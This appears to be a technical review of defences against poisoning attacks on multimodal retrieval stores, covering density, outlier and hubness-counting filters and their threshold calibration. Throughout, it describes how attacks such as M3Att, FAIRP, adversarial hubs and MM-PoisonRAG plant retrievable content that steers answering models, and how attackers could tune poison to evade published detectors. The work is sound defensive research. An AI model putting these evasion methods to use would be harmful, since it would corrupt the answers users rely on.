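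The table gives the area under the curve for two common image encoders. This is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Poison | ResNet-50: dₖ | ResNet-50: LOF | ResNet-50: LID | ViT-B/16: dₖ | ViT-B/16: LOF | ViT-B/16: LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 45.4% |
| Faint picture laid over the image | 99.8% | 99.9% | 54.9% | 99.7% | 88.4% | 12.9% |
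| Patch on images whose captions already mention the target | 96.8% | 97.1% | 88.2% | 69.2% | 71.5% | 70.3% |
| One image repeated with many false captions | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.6% | 95.7% | 98.5% | 79.0% |

Distance to the k-th neighbour did about as well as LOF, and LID was unreliable. LID's 12.9% means that poisoned images usually had lower LID values than clean ones, so flagging high values would have been worse than guessing. The low scores in the third row are less concerning because that attack worked only 19% of the time on ViT-B/16.

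These detection rates probably don't carry over to a vector store. Huang and colleagues' encoders had been trained on the poisoned images and had learned the trigger, so they placed those images close together and far from clean ones. A store's encoder normally wasn't trained on the attacker's images, so it may not group them this way.

The choice of comparison images also affects the score. Huang and colleagues compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs, using k = 16, instead of searching the whole collection. Among the images that scored as most isolated, they found a birthday cake picture whose near-copies appeared 798 times. A batch of 2,048 would contain fewer than one of these on average, so each copy looked isolated. Searching the full collection would have found hundreds of copies close together and given them a very small dₖ.

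If an attacker plants five similar images near one query, a density check with k = 3 finds that their nearest neighbours are each other, so the group looks dense. Setting k well above the likely number of poisoned images avoids this, as does comparing images with a random sample. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of poison to 10%, the local outlier factor (LOF) worked much better with k = 256 than with k = 16.

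Scoring the 2.3 million images took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, so speed is not an obstacle. False positives are a bigger concern because they do more harm in a vector store than in training data. Huang and colleagues removed the most isolated 10% of their data and retrained the model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Many of the removed images were useless, such as placeholders for pictures no longer available. But people use a vector store partly to find unusual images, and the filter could remove its only photograph of a rare beetle because that image would also be isolated.

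### Detection rates on text stores

Xian and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance as a filter on medical and legal text. Their attack places the target question at the start of a document and adds whatever the attacker wants the system to retrieve. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for known clean documents, so the filter flags about one clean document in 20. The filter detected almost all the poison in nearly every combination of collection, encoder and type of question, and more than 95% of the passages from *PoisonedRAG*.

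Both attacks copy the question into the poison, which probably explains much of this success. Xian and colleagues found that adding text to a question moves its embedding mostly at right angles to the original, so the dot product with the question stays high. Genuine documents were much farther from the questions they answered, about 70 degrees away when embedded with Contriever. The filter may therefore be separating passages that resemble questions from ones that resemble documents. Deleting the copied question, as Kumar and Sahaym did with other filters, could make this filter considerably weaker.

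The filter also needs clean documents related to the questions the operator wants to protect. These are easier to collect for a medical service with predictable questions than for a general image search.

Image stores may lack the contrast that made this filter work. When users search with photographs, the stored items are photographs too, so a copy of the query image has an ordinary embedding. Text search provides a similar contrast through the modality gap, so an image whose embedding has been moved close to a question's should stand out from other images.

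Attackers can also avoid forming a cluster. *CamoDocs* (2026) adds text to poisoned documents that spreads out their embeddings and leaves out the target question. It reports successful attacks against seven defences.

### Poison aimed at the centre of a cluster

Density scores flag images whose embeddings lie in sparse regions, so an attacker can evade them by placing poisoned images in dense regions. M3Att, the attack in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, does this in stores of medical images and reports. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy, so their embeddings form tight clusters. The attacker has a sample of similar images but doesn't know the queries. M3Att divides the sample into 40 clusters, averages the embeddings of the 50 most typical images in each, and perturbs one image per cluster to move its embedding towards that average.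 No pixel value changes by more than 16 of 256 brightness levels, and the poison makes up less than 1% of the store. The false information is in the accompanying reports.

The centre of a cluster is a good position for a poisoned image because queries can be more similar to the centre than to the genuine images. Suppose every pair of images in a cluster has a similarity of 0.81. The average of many such embeddings then has a similarity of about √0.81 = 0.90 to each of them. A new query from the same cluster also has a similarity of about 0.90 to the centre but only 0.81 to the genuine images, so an image at the centre would rank first. Real clusters are less uniform, and a query often has a few genuine images that are much closer than the average.

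An image at the centre of a cluster gets an unusually low LOF, so it looks more normal than the images around it. In the earlier example, an image the attacker adds at 0.15, in the middle of the shoes, has a d₂ of 0.05 and an LOF of 0.5, the lowest in the store. In the cluster with similarities of 0.81, a central image would have an LOF of about 0.73, compared with 1 for the others. An operator could flag very low scores as well as high ones, but near-duplicates and typical genuine images also score low, and an attacker could place the image slightly off-centre. No published study appears to have tested such a filter.

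M3Att tested several other filters on an image store, using the IU-XRay collection of chest X-rays and a CLIP encoder. The table gives the share of queries that still returned at least one poisoned item in first place or in the top five.

| Filter | First place | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.56% | 75.87% |
| Removes very dense and very sparse clusters of images | 30.88% | 72.94% |
| Removes results that differ from the other results | 29.56% | 74.13% |
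| Removes results with unusually high similarity to the query | 25.17% | 70.44% |
| Removes pairs whose image and text match poorly | 29.87% | 57.89% |

The filters based on clusters and outliers barely helped. The last filter cut the top-five success rate by 18 percentage points, more than the paper's claim of a largely unchanged rate suggests. The paper reports how often attacks survived filtering, but not the recall or false positive rate of any filter, so a different threshold might have produced a better or worse result.

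The paper also plots the embeddings in two dimensions, where the poisoned images lie in or beside the dense cores of their clusters. The plot is weak evidence about density scores because the plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances. The failure of the cluster filter is stronger evidence.

Keeping the encoder private may protect less against M3Att than against the attack by Ju and colleagues, which rarely transferred to another encoder. M3Att worked about as well when the attacker could only submit images and see how their similarity to the target changed.

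PoisonedEye, a 2025 attack, uses the same idea on everyday photographs. It moves an image towards the centre of a class, such as kitchens, so that one image–text pair can answer queries about any kitchen. In *DSPrompt*, Liu and colleagues found that the poison ranked first for 82.30% of queries on the scene collection Places365 and 71.40% on ImageNet. Their defence adds trained inputs to an otherwise unchanged encoder. It cut these rates to 6.71% and 4.40%, although its training had included this type of attack. They did not test whether a density score could find the poison.

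Realistic edits can also stay among ordinary images without being aimed at a centre. In a sample of edits from *Vis-Poison*, 98.9% stayed within a cosine distance of 0.2 of the original photographs.

### Whether FAIRP overshoots visibly

The image-only attack that Ju and colleagues describe in *FAIRP* (November 2026) takes the opposite approach to M3Att, pushing unrelated photographs past the best genuine result instead of towards a typical image. Its retrieval objective is

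L = max(0, b + 0.3 − s)

where b is the similarity of the best genuine entry to the query, and s is the similarity of the poisoned image to the same query. The penalty disappears only when the image beats the genuine entry by 0.3. If b is already above 0.7, that would need a similarity greater than 1, which is impossible, so the attack keeps pushing.

The large margin compensates for the caption. The store's captioning model describes the unrelated photograph accurately, and merging that caption with the image lowers the entry's similarity to the query. Suppose the best genuine entry scores 0.60 and the poisoned image reaches 0.90. If the caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the query and 0.20 to the image, the merged entry scores

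(0.90 + 0.30) / √(2 + 2 × 0.20) = 0.77

Merging the embeddings shrinks the lead from 0.30 to 0.17, so a check for unusually high scores at query time would work better on the image's own embedding than on the merged one. But even there, a genuine photograph of the same object could score just as high. Removing unusually high scores had only a modest effect on M3Att, though that attack isn't designed to produce such a lead.

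The modality gap can be used to check an image before any query arrives. In these tests, the system adds the embeddings of a query's photograph and question, so the attacker's target lies between the image and text regions. Suppose the photograph and the question have a similarity of 0.25. Each then has a similarity of 0.79 to their merged embedding, and any image with a similarity of 0.90 to that embedding must have a similarity of at least 0.44 to the question. That would be unusually high for an image and a text, since genuine images and their labels average 0.29. Such an image should have a large dₖ and Mahalanobis distance when compared only with other images.

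The caption may also reveal a poisoned image. Ju and colleagues show that captions usually stay accurate after the attack, but they judge this by comparing the captions' wording. In the retrieval encoder, the attack moves the image's embedding towards the query while the caption's embedding still describes the original photograph, so the two should match less well than a genuine pair. Measuring this would take one extra dot product per image. A similar comparison failed against the false captions of Edemacu and Shokri, but their attack deliberately kept each caption close to its image, which the retrieval objective in *FAIRP* does not require.

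Ju and colleagues did not test any filter based on norms, density or outliers in their paper or its supplement. They also don't report the similarities their images reached, so the size of the actual overshoot is unknown. An attacker who expected a density check could use a smaller margin, at the risk of losing places in the top k once the caption is added.

A second version of the attack targets the average of a group of related queries, much as PoisonedEye targets a class, so it may already be harder to detect by its margin over any one query. With 75 poisoned images shared among 25 groups, it succeeded on 51.6% of eligible queries on average, compared with 77.6% for the version aimed at single queries. However, its target still combines photographs with questions, so comparing its images only with other images might expose them too.

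## Counting how often each image is retrieved

An embedding's position matters to an attacker only because it determines which queries return the image. An operator can measure this directly by running many different queries and counting how often each image appears in the results. An image that appears for an unusually large share of queries is called a hub, and some hubs are poisoned.

### Hubs that nobody planted

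If an operator runs Q queries and each returns k images from a store of n, the average image appears Qk/n times. For example, 10,000 queries with 20 results each give an average of 40 appearances per image in a store of 5,000.

Retrieval counts are rarely close to even. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that counts form a symmetric peak only when most items are near neighbours of about equally many others, and that hubs, which are near neighbours of unusually many, skew the distribution. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes how hubs and "antihubs", which no query returns, become more common as embeddings gain dimensions, and gives odd music recommendations as one consequence. *GICDM* (2026) finds the same pattern in random data drawn from normal distributions, so hubs can arise without an attacker or unusual data.

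Hubs usually lie near the middle of a collection, where they are close to many queries. M3Att similarly places its poison at cluster centres.

### Making a hub from any photograph

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can turn any picture into a hub, an image that is retrieved for many different queries. The attacker embeds 100 sample queries, averages the embeddings and perturbs the picture until its own embedding is close to that average. No pixel value changes by more than 16 of 256 brightness levels.

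The main test used a store of 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, with 25,000 captions as queries and ImageBind as the encoder. One perturbed image ranked first for 21,136 captions. The most frequently retrieved natural hub ranked first for 102, and the average image ranked first for five.

The attack works because the average of many captions is closer to a typical caption than the matching photograph is. In ImageBind, a caption has an average similarity of 0.311 to its own photograph and 0.454 to the average of all the captions. The perturbed image reached 0.392, so a typical caption was closer to this hub than to the correct photograph.

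A hub is less likely to be retrieved when the query is a photograph, because the genuine matches are much closer to the query. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 bird photographs in the store and 5,724 others as queries. The table gives the share of queries that returned the hub.

| Encoder | Captions: first place | Captions: top ten | Photographs: first place | Photographs: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
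| ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 84.4% | 98.9% | 4.1% | 90.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 20.0% | 77.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

The top-ten figures for photographs make the attack look more effective than it is, because ten places are a twentieth of that store. They still suggest that where users search with photographs, counting appearances in the top ten or twenty should work better than counting first places. With the ViT version of OpenCLIP, the attack's hub came first only 1.9 times as often as the most common natural hub, a difference that a filter could easily miss. But it appeared in the top ten for 90.7% of queries, compared with 5% for the average image.

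The attacker doesn't need the users' actual queries. A hub built from video captions was the top result for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions, although one built from bird descriptions was the top result for only 4.8%. The encoder matters more. Zhang and colleagues built hubs on three encoders and tested them on a fourth. The hubs were the top result for about 76% of captions when one of the three encoders was closely related to the target, and for 0.2% or less otherwise.

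### One entry for every question

*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a hub to disrupt a complete question-answering system. In the fullest version of the system, CLIP finds five image–text pairs for a typed question, a second model selects the most relevant, and a third writes the answer. The global attack plants a single entry for all queries. The attacker starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until CLIP retrieves it, the second model rates it as relevant and the third answers "sorry".

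The abstract reports that one entry cut accuracy to 0%, but this was on WebQA with Qwen-VL-Chat both selecting the pairs and answering, where accuracy had been only 22.7% before the attack. On MultimodalQA, a single entry cut accuracy from between 46% and 59% to between 1.6% and 23.2%. Accuracy there fell by less than five percentage points when one model selected the pairs and a different one answered. The attack had full access to all three models, and Ha and colleagues appear to have optimised the image on the same questions they tested. A second version needs access only to CLIP but plants five entries, enough to fill all five places.

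Ha and colleagues report that both versions bypass every defence they tried:

- Rephrasing the question before searching made little difference.
- Perplexity and feature squeezing, which checks whether a model's output changes after blurring an image or reducing its colours, detected nothing. The thresholds were the highest values seen on clean data, which is very lenient.
- Comparing each image with its caption also detected nothing.
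- A detector that combined text and image signals flagged 4.0% of cases for the single-entry attack and 3.2% for the five-entry attack. Its threshold allowed a 5% false positive rate, so it did no better than chance. (A rate of 4% is odd for a single entry. Presumably it is an average over the questions.)

None of these defences counts retrievals. In one configuration, the planted entry ranked first for over 90% of the MultimodalQA questions, so counting retrievals over even a hundred test queries would have exposed it.

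### How the Adversarial Hubness Detector works

The most developed counting filter is an open-source scanner that researchers at Cisco and Tel Aviv University released in February 2026. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe these steps:

1. Sample queries. In their tests, the scanner used 10,000, half of them embeddings of random items in the store and half the centres of clusters of items. An operator can add real user queries.
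2. Retrieve the top 20 items for each query and add up the hits, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.
3. Convert each item's hit rate into a robust z-score.
4. Divide the queries into clusters and measure how evenly each item's hits are spread across them.
5. Add random noise to the queries and check whether the most suspicious items, by default the top 200, keep their hits.
6. Group duplicates and adjust their scores according to the size of the group.
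7. Repeat the count within each topic, and separately for hits where the query and the item are of different types, such as text and image.
8. Combine the scores and rank the items.

The choice of queries in step 1 could determine whether the scanner detects a hub. In an image store, the sampled items are images, but a hub aimed at typed questions has an embedding close to text embeddings. The average similarity between an image and a text in ImageBind is only 0.014, so image queries may rarely return such a hub. If users type their questions, the sample should include typed questions.

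Step 3 uses the same formula as the robust z-score for norms, with the hit rate in place of the norm. Suppose the median item in a store of 5,000 appears for 30 of the 10,000 queries, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 12. An item that appears for 400 queries then has a score of

z = (400 − 30) / (1.4826 × 12) = 20.8

while a mild natural hub with 90 hits scores 3.4.

Retrieval counts are skewed, so comparing their scores with a bell curve is misleading. Habler and colleagues note that a score of 6 in a bell curve corresponds to about one chance in 500 million. But in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) computed similar scores for 100,000 clean text documents, and among the 1% that queries returned most often, the median score was 6 and the 99th percentile was 16.

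The spread in step 4 is the normalised entropy

s(x) = −(1/log c) Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where c is the number of query clusters and pⱼ is the share of the item's hits that come from cluster j. With four clusters, an item that gets a quarter of its hits from each scores 1. One that gets 97% from a single cluster and 1% from each of the others scores 0.12. A photograph of a lighthouse should get most of its hits from queries about the sea, while a hub built to attract everything gets them from everywhere.

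The stability test is harder to interpret. Its score is the number of hits with noisy queries divided by the original number, and a high score counts as suspicious because a hub should keep its hits when the query changes slightly. Habler and colleagues also made hubs by averaging stored embeddings, and these lost up to 68% of their hits. They conclude that the test catches these "brittle" hubs, but their formula gives a brittle hub a lower suspicion score than a stable one. The noise in that experiment was also extreme. A standard deviation of 0.15 in each of 512 numbers gives noise with a length of about 0.15 × √512 = 3.4, more than three times the length of the query. The default of 0.01 gives a length of 0.23.

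The duplicate step could also help an attacker. It lowers the scores of large groups because they are often harmless boilerplate, so an attacker might add copies of a hub to make it look like a template. Exact hashing on arrival would prevent the simplest version of this attack, which uses identical copies. The scan by type is mainly useful for stores that hold both texts and images. If every query is text and every item is an image, every hit is between different types, so the scan only repeats the ordinary count.

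The combined score weights the z-score at 1, the topic and type scores at 0.5 each, the spread at 0.3 and the stability at 0.2. By default, the scanner labels everything at or above the 99th percentile "high" risk. It would therefore label about 10,000 items high risk in a million-item store with no poison, so the ranking is more useful than the label.

### When most images are never returned

The z-score example depended on a small store. In a store of a million images, the same 10,000 queries with 20 results each produce 200,000 hits, an average of 0.2 per image, so at least 800,000 images get no hits. The median and the MAD are therefore both zero, and the formula divides by zero.

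Habler and colleagues ran their scanner on a million items but don't explain how it handles this. Pathak and Sharma avoid the problem in their topic-level score by keeping the denominator at or above the smallest possible step in the hit rate, which is one divided by the number of queries. If hits have equal weight, an image's z-score then equals its number of hits. An image returned for 1% of the 10,000 queries would score 100, so a broad hub would still stand out.

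Weaker hubs would be harder to find, because even if the 200,000 hits fell on images at random, about 1,150 of the million images would get three or more. Averaging 40 hits per image, as in the store of 5,000, would take two million queries. A busy service may already have that many in its logs, and it could avoid a separate scan by counting results as it serves them. Logged queries have their own bias, since a news event can send thousands of people to the same genuine photograph, but the entropy score should help because those queries would be similar.

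### Results on small stores

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs among about 5,000 items in each of two image sets, Food-101 and MS COCO, and five in FiQA, a set of financial texts. They gave reviewers an alert budget and counted how many hubs were within it.

| Store | Alert budget | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Food-101 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 |
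| MS COCO | 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 |
| MS COCO | 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 |
| FiQA | 0.1% | 5 | 5 of 5 |

The image results show 90% recall at a budget of 0.2% and 100% at 0.4%. The paper also claims 100% recall at 0.1% on the image sets, which is impossible because that budget covers only about five items and there were ten hubs.

On Food-101, the z-score of the retrieval counts alone found eight of the ten hubs at the 0.2% budget, and adding the spread score raised that to ten. The full scanner found nine, so its remaining steps gave no visible benefit, though a difference of one hub could be due to chance.

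The test hubs were easier to make than real poisoned images, because Habler and colleagues optimised each one directly as an embedding and did not produce an image that an attacker could upload. For broad hubs, which match queries on any topic, this probably matters little. The real images in Zhang and colleagues' attack reached 86% of the similarity of an ideal embedding (0.392 against 0.454) and were still the top result for most captions. Pathak and Sharma found a modest effect in text. Their counting filter caught every broad hub that existed only as an embedding, but when they turned topic-specific hubs into actual strings of words, it caught 91% on average and 79% in the worst of five runs.

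A more serious limitation is that the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Habler and colleagues call this realistic, but they published the code, so an attacker can run the scanner on a practice store and weaken a hub until it passes, though the hub would then reach fewer queries. Pathak and Sharma measured this trade-off by penalising hubs for attracting queries outside their topic. Hubs that reached 25% of their topic's queries were still caught 92.5% of the time, but those that reached only 7% were caught 35.5% of the time.

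Recall would also fall if an attacker planted a very large number of hubs. Habler and colleagues report the area under the curve for the z-score alone at different shares of poisoned images.

| Collection | Up to 2% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| MS COCO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FiQA | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| PubMed (medical text) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
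| CodeSearchNet (program code) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

They attribute the decline to a shift in the baseline. Competition between the hubs probably contributes too, because each query returns only 20 items. If 30% of a 5,000-item store is poisoned, the 1,500 hubs can average at most 133 hits each over 10,000 queries, compared with an average of 40 across the whole store. An attack that large should be obvious from the number of uploads.

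To estimate false alarms, the researchers scanned a million text passages from MS MARCO, a collection drawn from search results. The 99th percentile of the combined score was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and all of the top 1,000 scored below 10. Planted hubs scored 13 to 17, and the researchers suggest investigating anything above 10.

However, the million passages contained no planted hubs. The scores of 13 to 17 came from the stores of about 5,000 items, where the median and MAD were different. Elsewhere, the paper reports z-scores above 20 for its planted hubs. The combined score adds other terms to the z-score, so the two ranges apparently come from different settings. A broad hub would probably stand out even more in a million-item store, but it isn't clear from this test whether a threshold of 10 would catch a weaker one. The scan also included no images, so the number of natural hubs in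 a large image store remains unknown.

### Counting before an image enters the store

A periodic scan leaves a hub active until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma instead count on arrival, using a fixed set of test queries. For each query qⱼ, the system keeps the similarity τⱼ of the tenth-best item in the store. A new item d would enter that query's top ten if its similarity were higher, so its hub score is

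h(d) = (1/M) · (number of queries with sim(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ)

where M is the number of test queries. Scoring and updating the stored values took about 3% of the time needed to add a document, most of which went on computing the embedding.

In a test with 5,571 queries and 100,000 text documents, a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary documents flagged any item that would enter the top ten for about four or more queries. The filter caught every broad hub, as did Cisco's detector on the same data. It also flagged 86% of the strongest natural hubs, and 94% in a second collection. Counting can't separate natural hubs from poison because both appear for many queries. Pathak and Sharma suggest using each document's source to tell them apart.

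The operator could also separate natural hubs from malicious ones by compressing each flagged image and measuring how far its embedding moves. A natural hub is an unaltered picture, while Zhang and colleagues' hubs depend on a perturbation that compression may disrupt. An attacker can prepare for this test too, but the hubs become less effective. When Zhang and colleagues designed hubs to survive compression, blurring and similar changes, the share of captions for which they ranked first fell from 85.1% to 24.6%.

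### Hubs that attract a single topic

An attacker who wants to mislead people about one subject only needs a hub that appears for queries on that subject. Zhang and colleagues made two kinds of topic-specific hub for the MS COCO store. Hubs aimed at all captions containing a chosen word reached the top ten for 61.7% of those captions, but only 0.7% of the full set. Hubs aimed at a cluster of captions with related meanings reached the top ten for all the target captions and 18.4% of the full set.

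Zhang and colleagues describe the second figure as a modest loss of stealth, but a counting filter would easily detect it, since it means about 4,600 appearances when the average image has 50. The word-based hubs would be harder to detect because they would appear about 175 times, which could easily be within the range of natural hubs.

Lowering the scores of suspected hubs instead of removing them protects poorly against cluster-based and word-based hubs. Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation, which reduces an image's score if it is close to many typical queries. It cut the rate at which the broad hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero. Cluster-based hubs still ranked first for 95.3% of their target captions, and word-based hubs for 22.9%, down from 28.6%.

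Habler and colleagues tested topic-specific hubs by planting ten of them alongside 15 benign hubs that attracted queries of every kind. With a review budget of ten items, the benign hubs filled all ten places, so recall was 0%. Recall rose to 100% when the scan used only queries from the target topic. The area under the curve for the full scan was 0.995, so if the store had about 5,000 items like the others, only about 25 clean items ranked above a typical topic-specific hub. Reviewing 50 items would probably have found most of the ten. Limiting the scan to one topic reduces review time, but the operator has to guess the topic or repeat the scan for each one.

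Pathak and Sharma tested counting within topics with five encoders and two text collections and found no reliable benefit. They explain that these encoders place all texts in a fairly narrow region, so a document that ranks well across a topic also ranks for some queries outside it. This fits the 0% result, because the topic-specific hubs in that test had high counts and fell outside the budget only because other hubs had higher ones. The exception was a small, distinct subject with 50 queries, where neither the overall nor the topic-level count detected a hub. A specialised part of an image store, such as a museum's coin collection, might have the same weakness.

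An attacker can also divide a topic among many items. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) planted 40 cooperating text documents in a store of two million. At least one of them reached the top five results for 72% of the topic's queries, and Llama 3.1, the answering model, gave the attacker's answer to 29% of the queries.

Counting retrievals within the topic might still expose such a group. In a smaller store of 500,000 documents, the 40 documents filled all five places for 35.4% of the topic's queries. On average, each one therefore appeared for at least 4.4% of those queries (0.354 × 5 / 40), which is a large share for one document.

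### Images aimed at one query

An image built for a single question is almost never retrieved, because hardly any other query returns it. Suppose the question and its close paraphrases make up one in 100,000 of the queries users send. A sample of 10,000 queries then contains 0.1 of them on average, and there is about a 90% chance that it contains none. In that case the image gets no hits, like most items in a million-item store. With a sample of a million queries, the expected count rises to ten, but a useful genuine photograph could easily have the same count.

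*Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) tested its own arrival filter against such attacks on text. The simplest poison has the same embedding as the target query, which guarantees that it ranks first. The filter let it through for 50.6% of 10,200 target queries. Queries on unusual subjects were the easiest to attack because few test queries were nearby. For the rest, moving the poison slightly away from the centre of all queries usually got it past the filter, and its similarity to the target was typically still 0.986.

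Ten such documents filled the top ten, and each one passed. When the researchers wrote them as ordinary text, the system repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target queries. A classifier trained on thousands of examples, using all the information available when documents arrive, caught only 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. It could not reliably distinguish ten poisoned documents about one question from ten genuine documents on a narrow subject. Pathak and Sharma report that a detector that also used the demand for each query at retrieval time caught all the attacks at the same false positive rate.

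An image perturbed towards a typed question may be slightly easier to catch. Genuine photographs are not very close even to their own captions, so an image moved very close to one question could also outrank them for many related questions. That may be why the cluster-based hubs appeared for so many captions outside their clusters. But the attacker can keep the count low by no longer perturbing the image once it outranks the genuine results for the target question. A realistic edit of a relevant photograph, as in *Vis-Poison*, should appear for about the same queries as the original, so its count should be ordinary.

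## Setting thresholds and testing a filter before relying on it

Retrieval counts, like the scores from the other checks, only rank images by how suspicious they are. The operator still has to choose the score at which to act, which is difficult because poisoned images are rare.

### Why nearly all alerts are false

Suppose 50 images in a store of a million are poisoned, and a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 45 of the poisoned images and about 10,000 of the 999,950 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alert in 200 is right. The share of alerts that are right is called the precision:

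precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of the store that is poisoned, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate.

The table shows how much lower the false positive rate would have to be. It optimistically assumes that recall stays at 90%. The review times are based on 12 alerts an hour, which Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, takes as typical for an analyst checking network alerts.

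| False positive rate | False alerts | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.4% | 837 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4% | 87 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 31% | 12 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 82% | 5 hours |

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for network intrusion detection systems. People tend to judge a test by its low false positive rate and forget how rare the target is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they later traced to this fallacy. They still preferred extra false alarms to missed attacks, provided that analysts could sort through them. Manual review is less helpful for a vector store, because a reviewer may not recognise a realistic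 edit as poison.

An alert budget limits how many images need review, but most of them can still be false alarms. In a store of a million images, a budget of 0.2% flags 2,000. If an attacker has planted ten, at most 0.5% of the flagged images are poisoned, even if the filter ranks those ten first. Habler and colleagues achieved 90% precision with the same 0.2% budget only because about one item in 500 in their small image stores was poisoned. For a large store, it makes more sense to set the budget as a number of images per week and review from the top of the ranking.

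### Which figures to ask for

The problem doesn't show up in the area under the curve (AUC) because AUC doesn't depend on how rare the poisoned images are. Ignoring ties, 1 − AUC is the share of clean images that score higher than a poisoned one, averaged over the poisoned images. In a store of a million images, an AUC of 0.995 means that an average of about 5,000 clean images score higher than each poisoned one. This is how the topic-specific hubs in Habler and colleagues' test could have an AUC of 0.995 and a recall of 0% within the alert budget.

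Accuracy is even less informative. In the example with 50 poisoned images, the filter classifies 99.0% of images correctly, while a filter that never flags anything scores 99.995%. Erbacher objects to accuracy for this reason, and found that papers use the same names for different metrics. Some define the "false alarm rate" as the share of ordinary items flagged, which is 1% in the example, and others as the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 99.6%. "Detection rate" usually means recall, but some papers use it for precision.

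The most useful figure is recall at a false positive rate the operator can tolerate, such as 0.01%, reported with the number of images behind each percentage. If a filter flags none of 1,000 clean images, its true false positive rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alerts per million clean images. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean images with no false alerts. Similarly, finding nine of ten planted images is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

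### Calibrating on clean images

A threshold from a published test reflects the images in that test, so the operator should set a new one using images from their own store. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe a standard procedure:

1. Collect n images known to be clean that played no part in building the filter.
2. Score them all with the filter.
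3. Score each new image x and compute its conformal p-value, which is low when few reference images look as suspicious:

p(x) = (1 + number of reference images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

4. Flag x if p(x) is no higher than α, the chosen false positive rate.

If four of 9,999 reference images score at least as high as the new image, p is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.05%, so an operator who has set α to 0.1% flags the image. If new ordinary images are random draws from the same population as the reference images, the expected false positive rate is at most α. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, so the method works for skewed scores such as retrieval counts.

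Low false positive rates require large reference samples. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an α of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 images. At that minimum, the threshold depends entirely on the highest-scoring reference image, and there is about a 5% chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 0.03%. A sample of 100,000 would be much safer.

A single threshold for the whole store can flag images from some sources far more often than others. If 90% of the images are photographs and 10% are scanned pages, a threshold that flags 1% overall could be flagging 0.1% of the photographs and 9.1% of the scans. Setting a separate threshold for each source fixes this, but 200 reference images from a source are too few to support a false-positive rate below about 0.5%. The operator should also decide which source's threshold applies to an image, because an uploader allowed to choose could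 pick the most lenient one. False positives can add up across filters, so five filters that each flag 0.1% of ordinary images could together flag up to 0.5%.

Tests on text stores suggest that a threshold that works for one collection may not work for another. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a three-stage filter whose second stage ranks retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem. Poisoned passages began to outrank genuine ones when they made up 21% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. The researchers had expected the ranking to work as long as less than half of the retrieved passages were poisoned. A formula they proposed to predict this limit failed on MS MARCO.

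### When the reference sample contains poison

Poisoned images in the reference sample usually make a filter miss more attacks, because their high scores raise the threshold. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reference images are poisoned, all of them score higher than the clean ones, and α is 0.1%. The filter then flags a new poisoned image only if it ranks among the top ten of the 101 poisoned images, which has about a 10% chance. A random sample is unlikely to contain this much poison when only 50 images in a million are poisoned, but an attacker could cause it by flooding one small source.

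Bashari and colleagues found this loss of recall on nine datasets. They warn that an attacker could cause the opposite effect with poison that scores lower than ordinary images, as an image at the centre of a cluster might on a density check. The threshold would then be too low, and the filter would flag more clean images. But their formula implies that the effect is small. If 5% of the reference sample is low-scoring poison, the share of clean images flagged rises only from the 0.1% target to about 0.105%.

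Deleting the most suspicious reference images without looking at them is a worse mistake. If the sample is clean and the operator removes the top 1%, a threshold then set to flag 0.1% of ordinary images will flag about 1.1%. Instead, Bashari and colleagues have reviewers label the highest-scoring images, perhaps 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. This works well for poison that a reviewer can recognise.

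### When to recalibrate

Like norms, density scores and retrieval counts need new thresholds after a change of encoder. Changing the search index can also affect these measures, because large stores use approximate search, which saves time by examining only part of the index. Mohanty and colleagues found that their fastest setting returned 72% of the true top five passages, compared with 98% at a slower one. The missing neighbours would make images score as more isolated in a density check, even though their embeddings had not changed.

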